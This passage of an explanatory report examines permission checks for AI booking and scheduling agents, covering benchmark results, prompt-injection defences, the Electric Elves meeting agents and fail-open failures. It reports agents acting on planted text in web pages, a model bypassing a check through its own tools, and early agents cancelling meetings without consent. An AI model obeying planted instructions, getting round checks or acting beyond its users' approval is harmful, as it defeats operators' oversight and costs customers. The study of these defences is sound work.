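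A state rule can't help with the remaining mistakes, because every write complied with the rules in the 35 wrongful runs left after the first check. In 21 of those runs the agent used the right tool with wrong details, sometimes along with an extra write, and in the other 14 it only made unnecessary writes. For the smaller Qwen model, wrong flights, payment methods and passenger data were the main problem from the start. An ask rule suits these errors better.

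Refusals could also reduce permitted work, but there is little sign of that in these tests. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, forbidden calls fell from 234 to 3 with the check, while permitted calls fell only from 119 to 113.

### The flight change in task 32

In task 32 of the airline set, the customer holds a basic economy ticket and wants different flights. The policy says that basic economy flights cannot be modified. It also says that any reservation, including basic economy, can move to a higher cabin as long as the flights stay the same and the customer pays the difference. The benchmark's reference solution uses both clauses in order:

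1. Upgrade the ticket and keep the flights. The policy permits this.
2. Change the flights. The ticket is no longer basic economy, so the policy permits this too.

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, the agent skipped the upgrade and tried to change the flights while the ticket was still basic economy. The check correctly blocked the call, because the policy forbade the change at that point. After an upgrade, it would have allowed the identical call. The block can look like over-blocking when compared with the reference solution, which contains the same flight change.

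This example also exposes a mistake in the combined list above, which forbade `update_reservation_flights` on every basic economy ticket. The airline has no separate tool for changing cabin, so that rule would block the upgrade as well and leave the customer with no way forward. The rule has to look at all three inputs:

```
forbid:  update_reservation_flights,
         if the ticket is basic economy
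         and the call changes any flight
```

The tool name identifies the action as an update, the details show whether the flights differ from the current ones, and the record gives the cabin. FORGE's airline policy contains a rule of this form.

A refusal is much more useful if it includes the reason. An agent that learns only that the call failed may tell the customer that the change is impossible. If it also learns that the ticket is basic economy, it can work out that an upgrade would help. The check can't make it do so, because a check of single actions can block a wrong step but can't add a missing one.

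### Guiding the whole sequence

In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) use a language model to turn a company's policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, looking up the record, checking eligibility, getting consent and making the change. During a conversation, a second model reads each new customer message, works out which step the agent has reached for each open request, and tells the agent what to do next. It accepts facts about eligibility only from tool results, so a customer can't complete a step just by claiming something is true.

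They compared it with an unguarded agent and with a checker that reads the conversation before each write and blocks the write if something is missing. All three used GPT 5.4. The test had a third domain, a phone company whose agent talks customers through technical faults. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed on all four attempts, a stricter measure than average success.

| Domain | No check | Check on each write | PolicyGuide |
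|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Phone company | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The large gain is at the phone company because so many of its rules concern the order of steps. Kang and colleagues estimate that 54.0% of its policy requirements do, compared with 4.7% for the airline and 3.6% for the shop. If a phone shows no signal, for example, the agent must ask the customer to check airplane mode, then the SIM card, and confirm the result after each fix. The agent may not write anything to the company's database during these steps, so a check triggered only by a write never runs.

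They also prove that even a flawless checker can guarantee the required procedure only if it runs before every possible deviation, meaning an agent's first departure from that procedure. Checking only write actions is therefore enough if and only if every deviation would be a write. This is nearly true for most booking rules, because a check at the time of the write can verify that the agent has read the reservation and obtained a yes. That is presumably why the airline gains only four points from the extra machinery.

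Even on the airline, PolicyGuide was better at helping the agent complete permitted changes, but checking each write was better at preventing forbidden ones. The agent succeeded on all four attempts in 34.6% of the 26 tasks that required a permitted change when it used PolicyGuide, compared with 19.2% under the write check. On the 24 tasks in which the agent should make no forbidden change, the write check scored 100% and PolicyGuide scored 91.7%.

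PolicyGuide isn't a permission check in the strict sense, and Kang and colleagues don't present it as one. Its judgements come from a language model and can be wrong. It blocks only the first unauthorised write after each customer message, so an agent that repeats the call gets through. It also costs about 40 cents per conversation, whereas a rule lookup costs almost nothing. An operator could run both, using PolicyGuide to advise the agent and a fixed list to control which writes go ahead.

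### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

The upgrade in task 32 is harmless, since the airline collects the higher fare before it changes the flights. The upgrade in task 7 is more troubling, because it lets a customer cancel a ticket that meets none of the conditions for cancellation. In the current version of the benchmark, the reference solution upgrades the ticket to business class and then cancels it, because business tickets can always be cancelled. The state rules permit both steps, even though the fare rules were meant to prevent this cancellation.

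Whether that is a loophole depends on what the airline intended, and the benchmark counts it as correct service. An airline that objected would need a rule based on past changes to the booking, such as refusing to cancel a business ticket if the customer upgraded it within the last day. The reservation record in τ²-bench shows the current cabin but not the earlier one, so the check would have to keep its own log of the changes it allowed. Basic economy has a similar gap, because the agent can't change the flights but can cancel the ticket within 24 hours of booking and book another.

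Spending limits fail in the same way if they apply only to single calls. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on which safety rules a check can enforce at all, uses the example of a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are today's earlier payments to a recipient and $c$ is the cap, the check permits a new payment $x$ only when

$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n + x \le c$$

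With a cap of $500, three payments of $200 each pass a rule about single amounts, but a rule about the running total blocks the third. The paper specifies that the date must come from a trusted clock, since an agent that could choose the date could reset the total. Agents under the same cap must also share one total. If a travel company runs four agents and each keeps its own count, together they can spend four times the cap.

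Another rule in the paper is that the agent sends nothing more once the user revokes its access. The check has to record the revocation and apply it to every later call, whatever the call's details. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a check written in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, also lets a decision depend on other things, such as what the agent has shown the user and whether it has already attempted the operation. Earlier attempts matter for bookings because, if the airline's system is slow to reply and the agent submits the booking again, each call is permitted on its own and the customer may end up with two tickets.

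The problem is harder with private information, because no single record shows that anything went wrong. An agent allowed to read a customer's documents and send requests to outside websites can combine the two tools to send the documents out of the company. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool.

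Their remedy is to check the whole set of tools before the agent starts. Each tool has a small policy covering how sensitive its data is, whether the data may leave the organisation, and which parts of the network the tool may run in. A program combines the policies and keeps the strictest value for each setting. If one tool handles confidential data, the whole session counts as confidential. If one tool's policy forbids sending data outside the organisation, no other tool may do so.

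The program has to check the full set of tools together, because checking pairs isn't enough. If one tool may run in networks A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C, each pair shares a network, but no network allows all three. A second stage tracks the data as the agent works and ends the session if what the agent has already read would make its next call a violation.

On a catalogue of 32 tools, the method's strict mode blocked 79.2% of pairs of policies and 95.5% of triples. This mode requires every tool to be cleared for the most sensitive data in the set. A looser mode without this requirement blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. Both modes block any combination of confidential data and a tool that sends data outside. This rule is reasonable for a company's internal files, but it doesn't suit a travel-booking agent well, because the agent has to give an airline the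 traveller's name and date of birth. A company that classed passport details as confidential could not run a booking agent under this rule. For such an agent, it makes more sense to limit who may receive the data than to forbid sending it.

### Text planted in an invitation or a web page

The permission check blocks a forbidden call even if a prompt injection led the agent to make it. But text planted in a meeting invitation, a hotel description or a web page can also prompt a call that the list permits, such as accepting a meeting or booking a particular hotel. That call looks the same as one the customer asked for, so a rule that checks only the tool, the details and the current record will allow it.

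Developers of permission checks have responded by recording where each detail of a call came from. FORGE keeps a graph of the conversation that links every message, tool call and result to whatever may have influenced it. A document from outside is labelled "untrusted", and so is everything that depends on it. A rule can then block an email to an outside address if its content depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive one.

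*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tested four arrangements on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions. The agent was GPT-4o. In every arrangement, the program repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself helps the agent stay on task. Each arrangement ran five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones.

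| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Allow-list of tools that a model picks for each request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Check where the target of each action came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

An allow-list drawn up for each request works surprisingly well for such a simple rule. It removes tools that the task doesn't need, so attacks that rely on those tools fail, but it can't stop an attack that uses the same tool as the task. Refusing every consequential action after the agent has read outside text is safer but nearly useless for booking, because the agent couldn't book anything after looking at a single hotel's website. Checking where each action's target came from recovers about half of the work that this rule blocks.

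Newer models may ignore more of the planted text than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. That would lower every figure in the middle column, but the stricter checks would still prevent the same work.

Yu and colleagues report similar failures in their own defence. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, their main rule lets the agent pay only people whom the user has named or who appear in the account's past transactions. No payment reached the attacker's account in 288 attacked runs, whereas 46.5% of attacks on the unguarded agent succeeded. In eight of the 288 runs, though, the planted text led the agent to pay somebody already in the account's history, which the policy permits. On the travel tasks, one unwanted calendar entry got past a rule that was weaker than the policy clause it was meant to implement.

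The same rule blocked a legitimate payment. A user asked the agent to pay a bill, but the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill, and the rule can't distinguish a genuine number in a document from a planted one. Completion of ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. Yu and colleagues attribute nearly all such losses, across the four kinds of task, to requests in which the agent acts on information it found by reading.

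They also tried Progent, a system in which a model writes new rules for each request, on the same banking tasks. It let 5.6% of attacks succeed. Most of these succeeded when the request didn't name the recipient, as in "pay the bill, like last month", because rules based on the request can't limit a detail it leaves out.

Booking agents nearly always act on something they found by reading. For example, a customer may ask for a quiet hotel near the conference and leave the agent to find one. A rule that permits only targets the customer named would refuse almost every booking, while a rule that permits any hotel in the search results gives no protection against a planted description. The operator can narrow the choice by permitting only hotels from an approved supplier. The check can also hold the booking until the customer has seen and approved the hotel's name, dates and price, after which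 the hotel counts as one the customer named. A planted description could still lead the customer to approve a poor hotel, but the agent can't book it without the customer's knowledge.

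## Forbidden and required actions in a meeting-scheduling system

The airline experiments all used simulated customers, but an older system, Electric Elves, worked on real people's calendars, and its users wrote some of the rules. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California used it to give its members software agents that could move their meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the system worked and what went wrong.

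Each user had an agent called Friday, which didn't use a language model. It had access to the user's calendar, tracked their location, partly by GPS, and could send them questions on a workstation, handheld computer or phone. If the user was going to be late, Friday could delay the meeting and notify the other attendees' agents, which then notified their users. It could also volunteer its user for research talks and order lunch.

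Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000. The Friday agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, including regular meetings cancelled for reasons such as travel. The agents usually made at least half of these delays without asking their users.

### Four failures of the first version

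The first version learned its rules from examples. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) explains that each agent built two decision trees, which are sets of branching questions that a program derives from past cases. One tree predicted what the user would choose, such as a five-minute delay or a cancellation. The other predicted whether the user would want to confirm the choice, so it was in effect a learned rule for when to ask. The agent learned this second tree from a check-box in its dialogue window, where users marked whether it should ask in similar cases.

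Five people tried this for two weeks, and the paper reports on two of them. One user's agent stopped making errors after ten meetings, and that user let it decide everything. The other user chose differently from one meeting to the next, so the agent kept making errors and the user never let it act alone.

When a tree's output was to ask the user, the agent waited indefinitely while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The group therefore had the agent decide alone if the user hadn't replied within five minutes. They then ran the system around the clock, and it failed in four ways. The table lists the causes and what the later version did instead.

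| What the agent did | Cause | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director | It had learned too broad a rule from its examples | Asks first, because a wrong cancellation has a high cost |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | Pynadath's time-out expired and the agent made the wrong choice | Can delay the meeting to give the user more time |
| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It applied a correctly learned rule but ignored the nuisance to the others | Makes one longer delay |
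| Volunteered Tambe for a talk he did not want to give | It had learned too broad a rule, and the time-out expired | Allows more time for an answer |

Five minutes was too short a wait to get an answer to most questions. Users took an average of five minutes to answer at a workstation, an hour on a handheld computer, and about two days when the question was whether to give a talk. Scerri and colleagues assume that a user is equally likely to reply in any minute, so if the average response time is $m$ minutes, the chance of a reply within five minutes is $1 - e^{-5/m}$. This is 63% at the workstation, 8% on the handheld and 0.2% for a talk. For talks, the ask rule was almost the same as permission to act after five minutes.

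The 50 delays had a different cause. Each five-minute delay was a reasonable response to a late user. A limit on delays, like the daily cap on payments, has to take earlier calls into account. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) puts such rules in a separate class from those that depend only on the current call.

### Weighing costs and ruling out a fourth delay

The group replaced the decision trees with a planner based on a Markov decision process. This is a model that lists every situation, or state, the agent can be in, the actions available there, the probability of each outcome, and how good or bad that outcome would be. A state combined facts such as the meeting's current time, the time left before it, the user's location and whether the user had replied. Each meeting had 2,800 states. For each one, the planner worked out the action with the best expected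 result, taking into account the steps that might follow.

For example, the agent might ask the user and then decide alone after $T$ minutes without a reply. The expected value of this plan is

$$EU = \int_0^T P(t)\,\big(Q_{\text{user}} - W(t)\big)\,dt \;+\; \big(Q_{\text{agent}} - W(T)\big)\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability density of a reply at time $t$, $Q$ is the expected quality of a decision by the user or the agent, and $W(t)$ is the penalty for keeping the others waiting until time $t$. The first term covers a reply that comes in time, and the second covers the case where none does. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone scored 14.8, asking and then deciding alone if no reply came scored 41.9, and asking and waiting forever scored −277.

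Each delay had a cost too. If $N$ is the number of times the meeting has moved, the cost is

$$\text{cost}(N) = g(N,\alpha) \;\text{ for } N \le 3, \qquad \text{cost}(N) = \infty \;\text{ for } N \ge 4$$

where $g$ depends on details of the meeting $\alpha$, such as the number of attendees, and on the length of the delay. The infinite cost works like a deny rule against a fourth delay.

A third delay carried a high but finite penalty, so the planner could still choose it. When Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for keeping attendees waiting, the planner chose a third delay in more states, because avoiding the wait more often outweighed the penalty for delaying. Only the infinite penalty ruled out an action regardless of the other values. An operator who wants to be sure that an agent never does something therefore needs a rule, because even a large finite penalty can be outweighed.

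Raising the penalty for waiting also changed how often the agent asked its user. It asked more at first, but beyond a certain point it asked less and decided alone, even though its decisions were poor, because the user might not reply. So the agent might rely on its own judgement just when a roomful of people was waiting.

After the change, the agents never repeated the four failures. Their remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early, and group members sent very few emails about delays. But the people who built the system were also among its users, and they say that user feedback was too subjective to show whether its decisions were optimal. Some users came to meetings a minute or two early so that their agents wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting. In their retrospective *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) write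 that the project was meant to study coordination among software agents but unexpectedly raised questions about autonomy, privacy and social norms.

### Rules that users could write

Users wanted to be able to overrule the planner, for example to make sure it asked them in certain situations. They often knew more than the designers about how quickly they would reply or how well they would decide, but few could have expressed that knowledge as probabilities and costs. The agent could have learned it from experience, but that might have taken many meetings, whereas a rule took effect immediately.

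Pynadath and Tambe (2002) introduced four kinds of rule in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* and proved that their planning method satisfies them. Each kind constrains the agent's plan, which specifies an action for every state. The table gives the probability that each kind requires, starting from the current state.

| Kind of rule | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The agent reaches the state with probability 0 | The meeting is at noon |
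| Forbidden action | The agent reaches the state and takes the action there with probability 0 | Deciding alone when the user is in the office at meeting time |
| Required state | The agent reaches the state with probability 1 | The other attendees know whether the user is coming |
| Required action | The agent reaches the state and takes the action there with probability 1 | Asking the user before the meeting |

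The two requirements in the table are invented examples, but some users did forbid their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and some forbade them to make decisions on their own in certain states.

Users entered a rule by choosing features of the state and setting a value for each. To stop the agent from deciding alone, a user forbade every action other than "ask". This rule is written as a prohibition but works as an allow-list with one entry. The AWS rule that denies every AI model except Amazon's is also an allow-list written as a prohibition.

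### How a prohibition spreads backwards

Suppose a user has a meeting at 11:30 and has forbidden her agent to schedule meetings at noon. At 11:10 she is still driving to the office. The agent can delay the meeting by 15 or 30 minutes, ask her what to do, wait, cancel, or tell the other attendees whether she is coming.

Suppose a user forbids meetings at noon and the agent is considering delaying one set for 11:30. It can't delay the meeting by 30 minutes, but it can delay it by 15, to 11:45. From there, another 15-minute delay is forbidden because it would move the meeting to noon, while a 30-minute delay to 12:15 is allowed. To keep the whole lunch hour free, the user has to forbid a range of times, which the system also let users do.

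Now suppose she adds two more rules. Once a meeting has moved, the agent may do nothing except ask her, because she wants to make any further decision herself. The agent also may not ask her anything before noon, because she is driving. Each rule is reasonable, but together they leave the agent with no permitted action once the meeting is at 11:45.

| Meeting time | Action | Result | Noon rule alone | All three rules |
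|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | Delay by 15 minutes | 11:45 | permits | forbids |
| 11:30 | Delay by 30 minutes | 12:00 | forbids | forbids |
| 11:30 | Wait, cancel or tell the others | No new time | permits | permits |
| 11:45 | Delay by 15 minutes | 12:00 | forbids | forbids |
| 11:45 | Delay by 30 minutes | 12:15 | permits | forbids |
| 11:45 | Ask, wait, cancel or tell the others | No new time | permits | forbids |

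Because the rules forbid every action at 11:45, the system can obey them only by never reaching that state. The 15-minute delay that leads to it is therefore forbidden too. In this way, a prohibition on a state extends back to the actions that could lead to it.

Let $F(s)$ be true if state $s$ is forbidden, whether directly or because of what must follow. Then

$$F(s) = \text{rule}(s) \;\vee\; \bigwedge_{a}\Big(\text{rule}(s,a) \;\vee \bigvee_{s' \in \text{next}(s,a)} F(s')\Big)$$

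A state is forbidden if a rule names it, or if every action in it is forbidden by a rule or could lead to a forbidden state. The planner starts with the states that the rules name and reapplies this definition until it finds no new forbidden states. In the example, it starts with noon, adds 11:45, and then rules out the 15-minute delay.

A permission check that looks only at the current call would allow the delay to 11:45, because no rule mentions that time. It would then refuse everything the agent tried next, leaving the attendees waiting for news. The planner avoids this dead end only because its designers listed the states and how each action leads from one to another. An operator who puts a check around a language model usually has no such list for the outside service.

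Looking ahead can also leave the user worse off than she intended. In the example, the agent can no longer delay the meeting, although she probably wanted a 15-minute delay. She would have to notice that her two later rules conflict and relax one.

Under this definition, the planner rules out any action that could lead to a forbidden state, even if the chance is one in a thousand. This is workable for a meeting with a few possible times, but an agent that faces many unlikely outcomes might have no permitted actions left. *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitor for AI agents, uses a less strict test. It estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state and intervenes when the estimate falls below a threshold that the user sets. This leaves the agent more freedom, but it no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid forbidden states, and the result depends on how good the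 estimate is.

To measure how much the users' rules restricted the agent, Scerri and colleagues combined all ten distinct rules and applied them to a version of the planner with 2,760 states. The rules eliminated 1,180 states, or 43%. In the remaining states, the average number of available actions fell from 3.3 to 2.5. The planner also needed 28% less time, since it had fewer options to compare. But even ten rules left many possible plans for the planner to choose from, and no single user had been willing or able to write that many rules.

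### What a required action adds

An agent that does nothing complies with every allow-list and deny-list. In the first version of Electric Elves, agents that waited indefinitely for an answer broke no prohibition, but they left people sitting in a meeting room. A required action, such as telling the attendees whether the agent's user is coming, makes this kind of waiting a violation.

A prohibition can sometimes require an action, because "wait" was one of the planner's actions and users could forbid it. One rule applied five minutes before a meeting, if the attendees had already heard whether the user was coming. It forbade everything except asking the user, so the agent had to ask. A permission check can't force an action this way, because it never runs while the agent waits. The phone company's troubleshooting steps posed the same problem.

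A permission check could still block a meeting move until the agent has asked the user, much as it can block a flight change until the customer agrees. But it can't enforce an action required after the move this way, such as telling the attendees the new time, because the meeting has already moved.

Requirements are also harder to guarantee than prohibitions, because the planner counts a requirement as met only if every possible course of events leads to it within a fixed number of steps. Suppose a user requires that she has replied before the agent acts. The agent could keep delaying the meeting and asking again, and if she had some chance of replying each time, she would almost certainly reply eventually. But no number of rounds would guarantee a reply, so the planner treats the requirement as unmet. A requirement about the agent's own actions, such as asking her once, is much easier to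 satisfy.

### When the rules conflict

Suppose the driver's rules also require the agent to ask her before every meeting. The agent can't do that for the 11:30 meeting without breaking her rule against questions before noon. The planner resolves such conflicts by preferring plans that break no prohibition, then plans that meet more requirements, and only then plans with a higher expected value, so the agent doesn't ask. This order extends the convention that a deny rule overrides an allow rule, but the designers could put requirements first instead.

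Because the planner works all of this out in advance, the agent can also tell the user that her rules conflict. A check that runs call by call would find the conflict only when the agent tried to ask.

The planner records whether a plan might break a prohibition but not which one, since Scerri and colleagues treat all violations as equally bad. If every available plan breaks a prohibition, only requirements and expected value can rank moving a meeting into lunch above cancelling one with the division director. The ordering also does not rank two plans that each meet a different requirement. A company that used such rules for bookings would probably want to rank them by how much harm a violation does.

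Most rule languages today have no way to require an action. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that neither Cedar nor Rego, another language for permission rules, can express an obligation. The paper proposes attaching duties to permissions. In its example, an agent may install software on a company's machine only if it accepts a duty to notify the head of information security. The program around the agent allows the installation and returns the duty along with the result. In a calendar, every permission to move a meeting could come with a duty to notify the attendees. The agent still has to carry out the duty, so the operator needs a way to find out if it doesn't.

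*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a program for AI assistants in cars that works out which required actions the agent still has to take. The program starts with the car's latest readings, adds the effects of later actions and the agent's proposed ones, and applies the policy to the result. It returns the missing actions in a form the agent can run directly. If an agent proposed to move a meeting with four other attendees but notified only three, a similar program could return the fourth notice. The car program also flags actions the policy doesn't call for, such as changing every item when only some qualify. It looks only one step ahead, so it wouldn't have predicted the dead end at 11:45, but it doesn't need a list of every state the agent might reach.

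## What happens when no rule applies or the check fails

When no rule mentions a call, the default rule decides whether it runs. A permission check can also fail to give an answer because the list won't load or the program has crashed. The check has failed open if the call then runs, and failed closed if the call stops.

Operators have to decide separately what happens when no rule applies and what happens when the check fails, because the default rule is part of the check and has no effect while the check is down. Suppose an airline's check refuses every unlisted call, but the program around the agent runs any call that the check hasn't blocked within a second. If the check crashes, the program will run every call, listed or not.

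A refusal also has to come before the call runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on measuring how reliably agents follow rules, distinguishes this from a later denial, which only withholds the result. If a booking call is denied after it runs, the customer still has a booking, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. The paper also argues for recording calls that never got a verdict as a third outcome, "unevaluated". If a travel company had 500 unchecked bookings, logging them as compliant would overstate its compliance rate, and logging them as violations would understate it.

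Security engineers class failing open as a fault. MITRE's *CWE-636*, a 2008 entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, traces it to designers who want a product to keep working so as to "minimize administration and support costs". According to the entry, failing open at the least gives administrators a false sense of security. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks the main risks to web applications, put the fault in its 2025 Top Ten under "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". That category also covers a check with no default rule, since one of the 24 weaknesses listed in MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* is a missing default case, where a program handles several listed cases and has no instruction for the rest. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* summarises the usual advice, which is to design systems that "fail closed". For bookings, refusing when a check fails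 is mostly right, but a traveller may lose a seat as a result, so the cause of the failure matters.

### How a check comes to give no answer

The list may be missing or malformed, or the software may fail to load the data it needs to enforce it. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in an open-source program that lets AI assistants run commands on a customer's AWS account. Customers could give the program a list of operations to deny or hold for approval. If the program failed to load the data it needed to enforce that list at startup, it kept running and skipped the check on every request until somebody restarted it. Customers who had switched on its fail-closed modes were safe. For the rest, a poor connection at startup could disable the list.

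If an airline had the same bug, its agent would process bookings and cancellations normally, including the forbidden ones. If the check failed closed instead, the agent would refuse even to look up a flight time, and somebody would notice within minutes. The AWS customers had another protection because their account permissions stayed in force. An airline can add similar protection by giving the agent a login that can't issue travel certificates.

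A misspelt rule causes a different problem, because the list loads and the check still returns a result. If an administrator denies `cancel_reservaton`, the rule matches nothing, so another rule or the default applies to cancellations instead.

The policy may also sit on another machine that the check can't reach. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, denies every call when the program that makes the decision crashes, times out or loses its connection. All the agents that depend on that machine then stop. This is especially awkward in a storm, when thousands of travellers want to rebook and the machine is probably more likely to fail because it is overloaded.

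Keeping a local copy of the list solves much of this, but the copy may lack a forbid rule added ten minutes ago to stop a faulty tool. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), another such design, avoids that risk by treating a permission as withdrawn whenever it can't reach the service that records withdrawals. The paper's reason is that an attacker could otherwise cut the check off from the network and keep using old permissions. Saved verdicts are riskier than saved lists. *Faramesh* reuses a verdict only for the same action under the same policy and in the same state, so a "yes" for a reservation doesn't carry over once the reservation has changed.

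A reachable check can still be too slow, so the program needs a limit on how long it waits. Checks against a list of fixed rules rarely reach that limit. Kodathala (2026) measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision for *aiAuthZ*, a check that runs on a separate machine from the agent, while the language models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds to produce each call. Checks that consult a language model are far more likely to time out, and they can also get a nonsensical reply.

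*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) found a bad example in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Its optional policy check asks a model whether a call complies with a security policy, and the model should reply with allow, deny or ask. The program allows the call if the reply is empty, if it can't parse the reply, or if the request to the model fails. Five of the six exit paths in this code allow the call. Two later safeguards would block the call on an error, but they never trigger because the check has already turned the error into an ordinary approval. If a booking service used the same check, a short outage at the model's provider would let every pending cancellation through.

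The outside service can also time out, leaving the agent unsure whether the booking exists. In Amazon's specification for appointment bookings through Alexa+, its voice assistant, the operation that creates an appointment can return a time-out error. It is also marked "non-idempotent", meaning that sending it twice can create two appointments. Alexa+ can't look up the appointment without its identifier, which it would have received only in the missing reply. Searching for free slots doesn't settle the question either, because a slot that is no longer free may have gone to another customer.

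*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested agents' tool calls under ten kinds of deliberate fault. Giving each action a fixed identifier, so that the outside system could recognise a repeat, prevented duplicates in the cases the study compared. But the outcome could remain unclear to the agent unless the software also compared its own records with the outside system's. A check that fails closed should therefore treat a booking with an unknown outcome as possibly made, and refuse a second attempt until someone has looked into the first.

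In the same study, a simple fail-closed arrangement had no lower throughput than the fail-open one. The full arrangement, which also kept lasting records, ran at about one-seventh of the speed. That slowdown would matter to a system making thousands of changes a minute, but hardly to an agent that makes one booking in a conversation of several minutes.

An unknown tool usually falls under the default rule, which in aiAuthZ is to deny unless the operator changes it. But some checks also need to know what a tool does, so an unknown tool makes them fail. *LEANGUARD* stops any call whose effect it can't work out, such as a call to a tool that nobody has reviewed or an order to buy shares with no price attached. Similarly, a $500 spending cap can't be checked against a hotel reservation with no total. Failing open would let the agent book the room at any price, whereas failing closed would require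 it to ask the hotel for the total first, which is usually easy.

A booking record that the check can't read is an especially deceptive failure, because the check may still return an approval. The τ²-bench airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. If the database doesn't answer and the program fills the gaps with zeros, the booking appears to be zero hours old with no flights flown, so the check approves the cancellation. MITRE's *CWE-455* gives a code example of the same mistake. When the lookup of a user's identity number times out, the program treats the blank number as 0, which is the administrator's number.

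The wording of a rule also affects the result. The combined list for the τ²-bench airline permitted `update_reservation_flights` and forbade it for changes to basic economy flights. Suppose the check treats any condition it can't evaluate as not met. If the fare class is missing, the forbid rule doesn't apply, the permit rule does, and the change runs, so the list has failed open even though its default is to refuse. A rule that permitted changes only when the fare class is known and isn't basic economy would have led to a refusal. *Sovereign Execution Broker* avoids the problem by rejecting the action whenever the outside service doesn't return its current state.

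Finally, an ask rule gets no answer if nobody is there to confirm. If the agent waits forever, the booking is blocked without anybody being told. If it acts after a time-out, it fails open, which is how an agent at the University of Southern California cancelled its group's weekly research meeting in 2000. When Claude Code runs without a screen, it ends the process once its automatic reviewer has blocked too many actions, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. A booking agent can often do better by holding the seat or slot, where the service offers that, and releasing it if no answer comes.

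### What the agent does after a refusal

A check that fails closed blocks one call but doesn't stop the agent from trying something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permission requests, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. This helps when a flight change is denied because the ticket is basic economy and an upgrade would allow it. It can be harmful when the check is down. An agent that can't change a flight might try to cancel it and book another, and if the cancellation goes through but the booking doesn't, the traveller has no flight.

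The agent may also bypass the check. When Kodathala connected the check to two agent programs but left the programs' own tools switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without consulting the check.

An error message that gives the reason for a rejection can help the agent choose its next step. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a check for robots controlled by a language model, returns a reason code with each rejection, so the program can distinguish a forbidden action from an expired order or a fault in the check. If the fare rules forbid a booking agent's action, the agent can explain the rules to the customer. If the check is not working, the agent should stop trying and say that the booking is unchanged. Anthropic's Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

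### An empty list

An allow-list with no entries ought to permit nothing, but some software reads it the other way. Gupta (2026), in *AgentTrustCI*, a tool for testing recordings of agents' calls before a release, applies an allow-list only if it has at least one entry. Kodathala's aiAuthZ has a list of web addresses that the agent may fetch, and an empty one refuses every fetch. For a call $c$ and an allow-list $A$, the two conditions for refusal are:

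$$\text{AgentTrustCI: } A \neq \emptyset \,\wedge\, c \notin A \qquad\qquad \text{aiAuthZ: } c \notin A$$

They agree except when the allow-list is empty, in which case AgentTrustCI permits every tool that its deny-list doesn't name. If an administrator removes tools from the allow-list one at a time, each removal makes it stricter until the last, after which the allow-list no longer restricts anything.

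AgentTrustCI treats a blank field as "no requirement", which suits testing because the author of a test often wants to examine one thing, such as the order of the calls. aiAuthZ decides on live calls, and its default policy has an empty address list so that a newly installed agent can't send data anywhere until somebody decides where it may. It is dangerous to move a list from one system to the other, or for a fault to produce an empty list by accident. If a program can't read its file and carries on with an empty list, it fails open or closed depending on what "empty" means in that system, and there may be no error to show which.

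Gemini CLI has a similar problem. If a tool has no security policy, the program asks the model to judge the call against an empty policy, which a call can hardly violate.

Operators can avoid the ambiguity by never using an empty list to permit or block tools. They can permit every tool with a pattern that matches every name, or block every tool with an explicit deny rule. The check can then treat an empty or missing list as an error and refuse to start.

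### Asking a person

An ask rule seems to answer most of these difficulties, since a person can decide where the list can't. Amazon uses one for every new appointment. Amazon's *Local Booking SPI* sets out the operations that a salon, spa or gym must provide so that Alexa+ customers can book by voice. A typical booking goes as follows:

1. `GetServices` matches the customer's request to something the business offers.
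2. `GetAvailability` finds open times.
3. `GetBusiness` fetches the business's cancellation policy.
4. The customer confirms.
5. `CreateAppointment` makes the booking.

Only the last operation changes anything, so the customer answers one question, at the point where a mistake would start to cost money. The question is whether they want a haircut on Thursday at three, which they know better than anyone else. Fetching the policy first lets the agent tell them about a late-cancellation fee while they can still say no.

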